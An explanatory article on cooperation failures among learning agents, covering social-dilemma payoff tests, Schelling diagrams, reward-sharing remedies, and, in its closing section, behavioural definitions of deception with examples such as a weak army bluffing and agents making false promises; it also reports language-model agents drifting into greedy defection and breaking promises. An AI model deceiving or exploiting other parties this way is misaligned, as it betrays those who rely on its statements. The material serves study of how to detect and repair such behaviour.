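# Deception and conflict among learning agents, and how to restore cooperation

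## Why agents that learn for themselves can leave everyone worse off

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each program, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions from its observations. An agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time. Agents that share a single reward form a team, while agents whose gains are always someone else's losses play a zero-sum game, such as chess. Most situations fall between the two. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard term for these situations, mixed-motive, which means that each agent has its own reward and would gain from working with the others, but might also gain from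 refusing to.

The simplest way to train agents in a mixed-motive setting is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. Du and colleagues trace it to work by Tan in 1993, which gave each agent its own copy of Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of the reward each action will eventually bring and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Independent learning takes little compute and needs no access to anyone else's reward. It is also the default when companies train their agents separately. But all the agents can end up earning less than they would have if they had learned less well.

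### Greed and fear

The cause shows most clearly in a game with two agents and one decision each, to cooperate or to defect. Four numbers describe the game. R is what each agent gets when both cooperate, and P what each gets when both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S (for "sucker") and the defector gets T (for "temptation"). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call such a game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

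- R > P: both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: cooperating together is better than cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together also beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition makes cooperation hard to keep. When T > R, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, a motive usually called greed. When P > S, an agent facing a defector does better to defect as well, a motive called fear. Both words only label differences between payoffs, so a program without feelings will respond to either.

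Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give it the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Together, the two players earn 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does, and 2 if neither does.

### What a learner does with these numbers

Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Both cooperate with probability pq, which gives the first agent 3. It defects alone with probability (1 − p)q and gets 4. Both defect with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), for a reward of 1, and cooperating alone earns it nothing. Its expected reward is therefore

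V₁ = 3pq + 4(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q.

The products of p and q cancel, so an agent's own cooperation lowers its reward by 1, and its partner's cooperation raises it by 3. The slope of V₁ in p is therefore −1, whatever the partner does. The partner's reward is V₂ = 1 − q + 3p, which has a slope of +3 in p. An independent learner follows only the slope of its own reward, so it lowers p and ignores the +3 effect on its partner.

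When both agents learn by gradient ascent, each repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. They start at p = q = 0.9, where each earns 2.8, and each step lowers both probabilities by 0.1. After one step each earns 2.6, having gained 0.1 from its own move and lost 0.3 from the other's. After nine steps neither cooperates at all and each earns 1. No individual step was a mistake, since an agent that stayed at 0.9 while its partner moved to 0.8 would have earned 2.5 instead of 2.6. A pair that started at full cooperation would fall in the same way from a joint reward of 6 to one of 2.

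In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analyzed this kind of learning for every game with two agents and two actions. They proved that the learners either settle on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither agent can gain by changing alone, or keep changing their policies while their average rewards match those of a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which leaves both agents worse off than if they had cooperated. Ignorance doesn't explain this result, because the learners in the proof know both payoff tables and see each other's probabilities.

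In terms of the two motives, the general formula for the slope in p comes to

−[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)].

Greed matters in proportion to how often the partner cooperates, and fear in proportion to how often it defects. Two other well-known dilemmas, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma in this respect. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from Leibo and colleagues.

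| Game | R, S, T, P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Slope in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2q |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 1 | −1 | 1 | 2q − 1 |

In Chicken, an agent learns to defect more often only while its partner cooperates more than half the time. Two learners usually end up with one defecting and the other cooperating, which gives them a joint reward of 5 when 6 was possible. In the Stag Hunt, two learners end up always cooperating if both start out cooperating more than half the time, and always defecting if both start out cooperating less than half the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one of these games in which the starting point makes no difference.

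### When everyone learns at once

The slopes for Chicken and the Stag Hunt depend on q, which changes because the partner is learning too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) gives the usual name for this, the moving target problem. An agent learning alone can settle on one fixed best policy, but when other agents are also learning, its best policy changes each time they improve.

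Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and keep training on it, even though other agents may have changed their behaviour since. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt the partner cooperated 60% of the time over the stored period but now cooperates only 40% of the time. The old data give a slope of +0.2, but the true slope is now −0.2, so the learner moves the wrong way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds that the learner's value estimates average over partner behaviour from different times, so they are not the value of any fixed game. A popular remedy is to base the value estimate on every agent's actions during training. Garrido-Merchán argues that this fixes the averaging but doesn't fix the stale data or stop partners from changing their behaviour.

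In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents defect because defection yields exactly 1 more at every q, not because of instability. But instability can hide this reason. Suppose an agent cooperated early on, when q was 0.9, and averaged 2.7 a round, then defected later, when q had dropped to 0.1, and averaged 1.3. An algorithm that compared these averages would rate cooperation higher, and might cooperate for a while by accident. Decent rewards in a training run are therefore weak evidence that no dilemma exists.

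Research on such learners goes back to repeated games, in which the same two agents play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) studied Q-learners in one such game, when most reinforcement learning research dealt with single agents, teams or zero-sum games. The Q-learners all learned to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed rule that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, but they all had difficulty against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this to the partner's constant adaptation and to its starting without a policy for encouraging cooperation. The learners that did best used a longer history of moves, stored their estimates in lookup tables rather than recurrent neural networks, and explored for longer.

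Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, cite that experiment as evidence that small networks tend towards constant defection, though Sandholm and Crites described a milder difficulty. They then tested whether large language models do the same. There was some reason to hope not, since these models have already been trained on human writing and on human preferences about good behaviour. Piche and colleagues took open models from several families, removed the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" from the instructions, relabelled the two actions A and B, and trained each model to maximise its own reward while playing against itself. Every model's rewards in the repeated game started above the level of greedy play and drifted down to it. The same happened in two bargaining games, where the Qwen models first improved and then collapsed.

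### Low reward has more than one cause

A group of agents can earn little without being in a social dilemma. They may have failed to coordinate, or they may not have learned the task. These problems need different remedies, so it is worth telling them apart.

In the bargaining game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. If both report their hands truthfully and all the coins go to the agent that values them more, that agent gets 100 and the other gets 0. The roles change between rounds, so each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 in one role and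 5 in the other, for an average of 27.5.

Agents that Piche and colleagues trained on their own rewards earned an average of 27.5, while agents trained with the same model and algorithm to maximize the sum of both rewards earned 49.9. The agents could therefore do the task, and the incentive was at fault. The greedy agents still communicated, mostly telling each other the truth about their hands, but then they asked for all the coins. When a greedy agent met one trained on the sum, it earned 50.6 and its partner earned 17.5. These four averages satisfy all the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a lopsided one. Being greedy gains an agent only 0.7 against a cooperative partner (the "greed" motive), but 10 against a greedy one (the "fear" motive).

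Poor learning can produce almost the same figure. In another experiment, Piche and colleagues used a training method that does lead to cooperation in this game, but removed a component that reduces noise in the learning signal. Those agents earned 27.0 because their learning had stalled close to where the untrained model began, not because they had turned greedy. Final rewards of 27.0 and 27.5 are too close to reveal this difference, but a bonus for cooperating would target the wrong problem in the agents that earned 27.0. The two problems are even harder to tell apart in games that unfold over many steps, where cooperation is a skill. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent must then learn how to cooperate while also learning whether to, and that cooperating may be harder to learn than defecting, or the reverse.

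Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5 driving on the same road. One was trained on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on the Indian convention of pulling to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Neither driver had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle. They failed because they lacked a shared convention, and larger rewards would not have given them one.

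Agents can also coordinate on an inferior outcome. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a game with two excellent joint choices, a penalty for mixing them up, and a mediocre third option that carries no penalty. Learners that cannot predict each other tend to settle on the mediocre option. The Stag Hunt poses a similar problem. Garrido-Merchán calculates that when hunting together is worth 4 and playing safe is worth 3, noisy independent learners end up playing safe with probability 0.99995 as the noise becomes small. More data or a larger network would not help them. The Stag Hunt satisfies the inequalities that define a social dilemma, but the only motive to defect is fear that the partner will, so assuring agents that their partners will cooperate is enough to fix it. The same assurance does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent certain of its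 partner's cooperation still gains 1 by defecting.

Two checks distinguish most cases. The first compares the agents' total reward with what the same agents achieve when trained on the summed reward, or with what a central planner could achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the planner gets 6 and the independent learners get 2. Economists call this ratio, here 3, the price of anarchy, and Garrido-Merchán warns against mistaking it for a failure of optimisation. If agents do well when trained on the summed reward, they are capable of the task. A bad result proves little, because a shared reward is harder to learn from. As Du and colleagues explain, it does not show which agent earned it. The second check is to pair agents from separate training runs. If agents that did well with their own training partners do badly with strangers, the cause is probably a private convention.

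### The order of repair

The reason agents fail to cooperate must be diagnosed first, since an incentive to cooperate won't help agents that lack a convention or have not learned the task. If the agents exchange messages or hold private information, the next step is to check whether they deceive one another. An agent deceives another when it serves its own goals by causing the other to believe something false that it does not believe itself. Reward figures alone are not enough to detect this.

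Choosing an intervention makes sense only after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the intervention must turn the slope of −1 into a positive number. A designer can change the rewards, let agents pay one another, or enforce agreements. Other designers have changed the learning rule so that an agent allows for its effect on what its partner learns, or have altered the environment or the mix of agents in it. The last step is to test the result with held-out partners, which are agents that played no part in training, and to check that the new cooperation does not harm anyone outside the group.

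## Testing whether an environment rewards conflict

Most environments do not come with four payoffs, as the games in the previous section did. An agent may move around a map for a thousand steps, and no single step amounts to cooperating or defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply these labels to whole policies. They call an environment a sequential social dilemma when the returns from its cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the inequalities for a social dilemma. A designer can test whether an environment is one by measuring those returns.

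### Filling in the payoff matrix

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a behavioural measure that would reveal defection in this environment, such as how often an agent attacks.
2. Obtain policies from both ends of the measure. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents in conditions that made them peaceful and others in conditions that made them aggressive. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative and policies above a higher one as defecting. Those in between belong to neither set.
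3. Play the policies against each other in the environment under test: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
4. Average each side's return over many episodes. The averages are estimates of R, S, T and P, and together they form the empirical payoff matrix.
5. Check the inequalities.

Suppose two agents compete for apples, and a designer tests the same policies in a version of the environment with few apples and in one with many. The returns below are invented.

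| Pairing | Payoff | Few apples | Many apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful agent with a peaceful one | R | 30 | 90 |
| Peaceful agent with an aggressive one | S | 12 | 86 |
| Aggressive agent with a peaceful one | T | 37 | 84 |
| Aggressive agent with an aggressive one | P | 17 | 80 |

With few apples, R is greater than both P and S, and 2R = 60 is greater than T + S = 49. Greed (T − R) is 7 and fear (P − S) is 5, so the environment is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With many apples, greed and fear are both −6. An agent then gets 6 fewer apples by being aggressive, whatever its partner does, so there is no dilemma. Averages from a limited number of episodes are noisy, so the size of each difference matters as well as its sign. If each average had a standard error of 1, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 1.4, so a fear of 5 would be convincing but a fear of 1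 would not.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues introduced the test with two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Neither firing nor being hit changes anyone's reward directly, so an agent's only reason to attack is to have the apples to itself. They measured how often an agent fired while both were in play.

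In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf can cooperate by finding its partner before the hunt, or by finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf. Defection was measured by how often a wolf captured the prey alone.

Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value estimates of Q-learning, and learned independently in episodes of 1,000 steps. After 40 million steps of Gathering, agents attacked more where apples grew back slowly and where a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the attack rate were almost always increases. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the reward for joint captures was larger and when the capture distance was larger.

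Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken games and Stag Hunts, depending on its settings.

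The experiment also varied settings of the agents themselves, including the discount factor, which is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Agents with a higher discount factor, which are in effect more patient, attacked more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because the benefit of attacking comes late. Suppose an agent gives up one apple now to remove its rival and gains two extra apples 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those two apples are worth 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.21 now, so the attack is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth about 0.01. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents stayed peaceful, since one agent could not have collected them all. Patient wolves also defected more, which this explanation doesn't cover.

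Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, defecting takes more skill than cooperating, because an agent must aim at a moving rival to attack but can pick apples almost without regard to anyone else. In Wolfpack, cooperating takes more skill because the wolves have to coordinate. Upgrading the agents could therefore reduce conflict in one environment and increase it in another, even if both have the same kind of payoff matrix.

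In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) also found that agents can fail to learn a policy that would benefit them. They built eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid, which differed only in whether the starting positions and the stag's movements were random. Each agent gained 25 when they caught the stag together, gained 2 for a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. In five versions, independent learners often hunted together. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always settled for plants and a joint reward of about 4 instead of 50. If the game were a single choice between stag and plant with these payoffs, hunting the stag would be better whenever the partner hunted it more than 3/26 of the time, or about 12%. A payoff matrix is therefore not enough to predict whether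 agents will learn the policies that would benefit them.

### More than two agents

With five agents and two kinds of policy, a full payoff table has 32 cells. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, so a Schelling diagram can replace the table with two curves. When k of the other agents cooperate, C(k) is an agent's average return from cooperating and D(k) is its average return from defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, C rises from 0 to 3 when the other agent switches to cooperation, and D rises from 1 to 4, so D is always 1 higher.

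Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma to N agents in this way. In the notation used here, the conditions are:

- C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): cooperating together is better than cooperating alone.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

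They applied the test to two games that have since become standard. Each has five agents, apples that give a reward of 1, and a beam that subtracts 50 from its target's reward and 1 from its user's. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste collects in a river elsewhere on the map and slows their growth. New waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the river, and at that level no apples grow. Every episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so an agent must leave the field and clean the river before anyone can eat. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give up some reward to provide something that everyone shares.

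Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals use up a shared resource. At each step, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares: 0.05 with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, no more grow there for the rest of the episode.

Hughes and colleagues created cooperators and defectors by changing what agents could do. In Harvest, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the cooperators a small group reward. The resulting diagrams confirmed that both games are social dilemmas, and researchers have since used the games to test many of the remedies described later.

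A Schelling diagram also shows where a group is likely to end up. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) includes one for a forerunner of Harvest in which a beam removes its target for 25 steps. It compares agents that used the beam with agents that did not. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, no matter how many others held back, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. Early in training, each agent that gave up the beam had lowered everyone's returns. A diagram therefore describes the incentives among policies from one stage of learning, and a designer should redraw it as the agents improve.

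The two curves are averages, so they can mislead when agents have different abilities or rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the inequalities separately for each agent, so every agent must prefer mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to being exploited. Averages could satisfy these conditions even if one agent did better under mutual defection, and that agent would have no reason to accept a repair that the others wanted.

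### Four measures of a group

Payoff tests describe incentives. Perolat and colleagues defined four measures to track how a group behaves during training. Let Rᵢ be agent i's total reward in an episode of T steps with N agents.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | ΣRᵢ / T, the group's reward per step | Who receives the reward |
| Equality | 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ\|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N ΣRᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient | Whether the agents are equally well off or equally badly off |
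| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect rewards | How much they collect |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play, not removed by a beam | Harm done without the beam |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equality is 1 under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, even though mutual defection gives each agent a reward of only 1. Equality is 0.5 when one agent exploits the other. An agent that picks a single apple at step 900 scores higher on sustainability than one that picks apples steadily from start to finish. Fines can lower total reward even when the agents eat just as many apples, and if the total approaches zero or turns negative, the equality formula no longer gives a meaningful result.

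The measures are most useful together, as the training of Perolat and colleagues' agents shows. For about 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam, because it gained them nothing while food was plentiful. Peace rose and efficiency was high. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After that, they learned to attack one another with the beam over the remaining apples. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, because removing agents from the map gave the apples time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.

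Peace and efficiency had to be measured together, because peace alone would not have revealed the collapse and efficiency alone would have made the fighting look like a return to cooperation. Measuring equality also showed that inequality was higher on maps whose regions had a single entrance than on open maps, because the first agents to learn to keep others out took most of the reward.

### How researchers run the test now

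The main obstacle used to be computing time, since the test requires training several sets of agents and then having them play in every combination. SocialJax, a suite of nine environments, has made this much faster by running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a billion steps of a simple two-agent game take under 3 hours, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours in an older suite, Melting Pot, depending on the training software.

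Guo and colleagues train cooperators on the whole group's total reward and defectors on their own individual rewards. They mix the two in every proportion, average the returns over 30 episodes, and draw a Schelling diagram. All nine environments gave agents a motive to defect, either fear or greed. The motive was fear in the open version of Harvest, where a single defector could do severe damage by taking the last apples. It was greed in Clean Up, the suite's version of Cleanup. Apples grew there only if at least three cooperators cleaned, and once enough did, an agent gained by leaving the work to them.

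Guo and colleagues also track a behavioural measure for each game, but such measures need checking against returns. In Harvest, the measure is the number of apples left on the map, where more apples suggest more cooperation. In the open version, agents trained to be fully altruistic left about 38 apples, compared with 24 for agents trained on the common reward. But the altruistic agents' total return was about 255 instead of 420, because they left apples for one another that nobody picked.

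The same inequalities apply to language-model agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which played five trials on the same map and kept notes between them. This setup can distinguish failure to understand an environment from failure to cooperate in it. In Clean Up, agents made nearly all their discoveries about the rules in the first two trials, and almost every model's return rose from the first trial to the second. For several models, the return then gradually fell, and fewer agents did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples, including the team of the strongest model, whose notes described the dilemma.

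### How much self-interest a game allows

Identifying fear or greed as the motive for defecting doesn't show how much it would take to overcome it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates this for agents that each keep a share s of their own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do. A high s* means that agents need to share only a little of their reward.

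In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. After sharing, it keeps s of the loss and receives 1 − s of its partner's gain, so the slope of its reward in p becomes

−s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 4s.

This is positive when s is below three quarters. At three quarters, an agent is indifferent because it gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, whether it cooperates or defects. Independent learners will therefore move towards cooperation only if each agent gives away more than a quarter of its reward.

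Chicken and the Stag Hunt both have a self-interest level of two thirds. This makes the Stag Hunt look harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the measure requires cooperation to be the better choice even against a defector. In the Stag Hunt, agents would cooperate without sharing rewards if they were sure their partner would too. The self-interest level is a demanding standard, suited to cases where agents can't rely on one another.

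The level also falls as groups grow. Suppose that defecting still gains an agent 1, and that cooperating gives the others 3 in total, split equally. With n agents, an agent does better by cooperating when s < 3/(n + 2). Willis and colleagues calculate a limit of 3/5 for three agents, and the same formula gives 1/3 for seven. If each agent's cooperation helps only one neighbour, agents can share more selectively. Willis and colleagues show that three agents arranged in a circle can each keep three quarters of their reward, provided that each gives the remaining quarter to the agent whose cooperation it depends on.

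In larger environments, the level has to be measured experimentally. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained agents on their own rewards so that the agents would begin with selfish habits. The researchers then lowered s in stages, training for 18 million steps at each, and looked for the largest s at which total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. With seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, average total reward rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. These levels are close to the 1/3 for a seven-agent Prisoner's Dilemma. Comparing them with the 3/4 for the two-agent version would exaggerate the difficulty of the games.

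Agents can sometimes cooperate above the estimated level. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, groups with a slightly larger s also came to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimate is best read as the largest share that agents can keep and still escape established defection.

The experiment also included a game, Externality Mushrooms, that only seemed to reward conflict. Agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Sharing rewards did not increase the total. A Schelling diagram then showed that agents generally did better for themselves by choosing the cooperative policy, because eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow. Agents trained without a gradual increase in group size had missed this delayed benefit and eaten almost only red mushrooms, so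 they needed better training rather than a new incentive.

Guo and colleagues ran a coarser version of the experiment in SocialJax. Instead of s, they varied the weight an agent gives to every other agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (common reward). For the two-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, the weight must exceed 1/3. The last column below gives the smallest weight they tried that achieved at least 95% of the best return.

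| Environment | Main motive to defect | Return, individual reward | Return, common reward | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | Greed | 446 | 726 | 0.25 |
| Coins | Fear | 39 | 164 | 0.5 |
| Clean Up | Greed | 0 | 970 | 0.5 |
| Mushrooms | Fear | 232 | 398 | 0.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Greed | 144 | 227 | 0.5 |
| Harvest: Closed | Fear | 71 | 338 | 0.75 |
| Harvest: Partnership | Fear | 69 | 342 | 0.75 |
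| Harvest: Open | Fear | 67 | 420 | 1 |
| Gift Refinement | Fear | 105 | 505 | 1 |

In Clean Up, a weight of 0.5 produced a return of 1,780, far more than the common reward did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward.

The numbers depend on the implementation. Willis and colleagues' result for Commons Harvest corresponds to a weight of 0.4, but in SocialJax's open Harvest game a weight of 0.5 produced only 283 of a possible 420. The two games are based on the same idea, but their maps, regrowth rules and training procedures differ, so a designer needs to measure the environment that the agents will use.

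### Does the answer depend on the threshold?

Every payoff matrix and Schelling diagram depends on a decision about which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so they had to pick thresholds. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) likewise notes that Schelling diagrams only work if one can divide policies into two groups.

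The choice can change the result even in a game as simple as Chicken. With the payoffs given earlier (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), suppose that each policy swerves with a fixed probability, and that three analysts use different cutoffs for classifying policies as cooperative or defecting.

| Cooperators swerve | Defectors swerve | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
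| 90% | 10% | 2.88 | 1.12 | 3.52 | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.64 | Chicken |
| 90% | 60% | 2.88 | 2.22 | 3.12 | 2.28 | 0.24 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 40% | 10% | 1.68 | 0.72 | 1.62 | 0.48 | −0.06 | −0.24 | No dilemma |

Analysts who use different thresholds can reach different diagnoses even when their arithmetic is correct. In Chicken, the better choice depends on how often the partner swerves, so only policies near the two extremes reveal the whole game's structure. The thresholds matter less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the slope is −1 everywhere. Moving them closer together only shrinks greed and fear, until noise hides both. A designer can't know in advance which case applies, so it is worth repeating the test with several thresholds and reporting any change in the diagnosis.

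Guo and colleagues select policies by how they were trained, which avoids setting a cut-off on behaviour but still compares only two kinds of policy. The two kinds may be more alike than one would expect from their labels. In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiment, the "defectors" also cleaned the river, but typically waited until it was dirtier.

Other definitions don't use the labels. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of rewards, and a social dilemma as a game in which no such policies form an equilibrium. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a dilemma as a game whose price of anarchy is above 1. The two definitions can classify the same game differently. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together maximises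 the sum of rewards and is an equilibrium, so the first definition excludes it. But the price of anarchy, which is usually calculated from the worst equilibrium, is 8/2 = 4, so the second definition includes it.

Both definitions avoid thresholds, but they require knowing the game's equilibria and its best possible total. In a large environment, a designer has only the policies that training happened to find. In Externality Mushrooms, selfish training ended with a low total, but the agents were not at an equilibrium, since each would have gained by switching to the cooperative policy. Comparing totals alone would have wrongly suggested a dilemma. Playing selfish and cooperative policies against each other revealed the mistake, so the matrix remains a useful check even on definitions that don't need it.

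## Finding out whether agents deceive one another, and why

A payoff matrix shows what agents gain by defecting, but not whether they also mislead one another. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split mostly told the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin. In an experiment described below, other agents cooperated yet broke nearly every promise they made. Researchers therefore need to define and measure deception separately from defection.

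### A testable definition

The definition of deception given earlier depends on belief and intention, which are awkward to test in a program because nobody can simply look them up in a neural network. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, avoid the problem by defining both terms through behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of what influences what in a game, including chance events, decisions and rewards. With one, a researcher can change a single element and work out what each agent would have done instead. The definitions are:

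- **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an effect if that effect is the reason for its decision. Had the effect been certain anyway, it would have decided differently.
- **Deception.** A sender deceives a target about a statement if the sender intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the statement although it is false, and the sender does not believe it.

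Their main example is a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the army knows which. It either defends or retreats, and then its opponent decides whether to attack. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone.

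In one equilibrium, the army always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the opponent would then attack. An opponent facing a defending army gets 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking.

When the army is weak, defending meets all three conditions for deception. The opponent acts as though the army were strong, and would attack if it knew otherwise. The army defends to prevent an attack, because if the opponent never attacked, a weak army would do better to retreat. The army defends whether or not it is strong, so by the behavioural definition it does not believe that it is strong.

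The conditions rule out several things that look like deception. If a submarine truthfully reports the position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the sender did not intend the false belief. If a tennis umpire mistakenly calls a ball in, the umpire believes the call. A bluff that nobody believes is not deception either, because it creates no false belief, though it may still be an attempt to deceive.

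Silence is harder to classify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of cheap talk, in which messages can be false, from models of verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but not lie. Withholding information deceives a listener only if the listener draws a false conclusion from the silence and the sender stayed silent to bring that about.

The war game also shows a weakness in the definition. The opponent can work out that one defending army in ten is weak, so it takes a calculated risk. Under the definition, it counts as believing that the army is strong only because it acts as it would if it were certain. Ward and colleagues accept that a graded measure of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

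### Why deception depends on listeners

Suppose two agents announce their moves before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one promises to cooperate but then defects. If its partner only maximises its own reward, the partner will defect whatever it hears. The partner would have done the same if it had known the promise was false, so the promise did not deceive it.

A false promise can deceive a conditional cooperator that cooperates whenever its partner promises to. An honest partner gets 3, while a liar gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If the cooperator stops trusting promises and defects, both get 1. Compared with honest cooperation, lying earns the liar 1 more a round while the cooperator trusts it and 2 less a round afterwards.

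The Stag Hunt shows how much lying a listener can tolerate. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), suppose that a share f of promises to hunt the stag are false. A listener that joins the hunt gets 4(1 − f) on average, and one that hunts a hare gets 3(1 − f) + f. Joining is better when f is below one half. Above that, the listener does better to ignore every promise, including the true ones, so liars can no longer exploit it.

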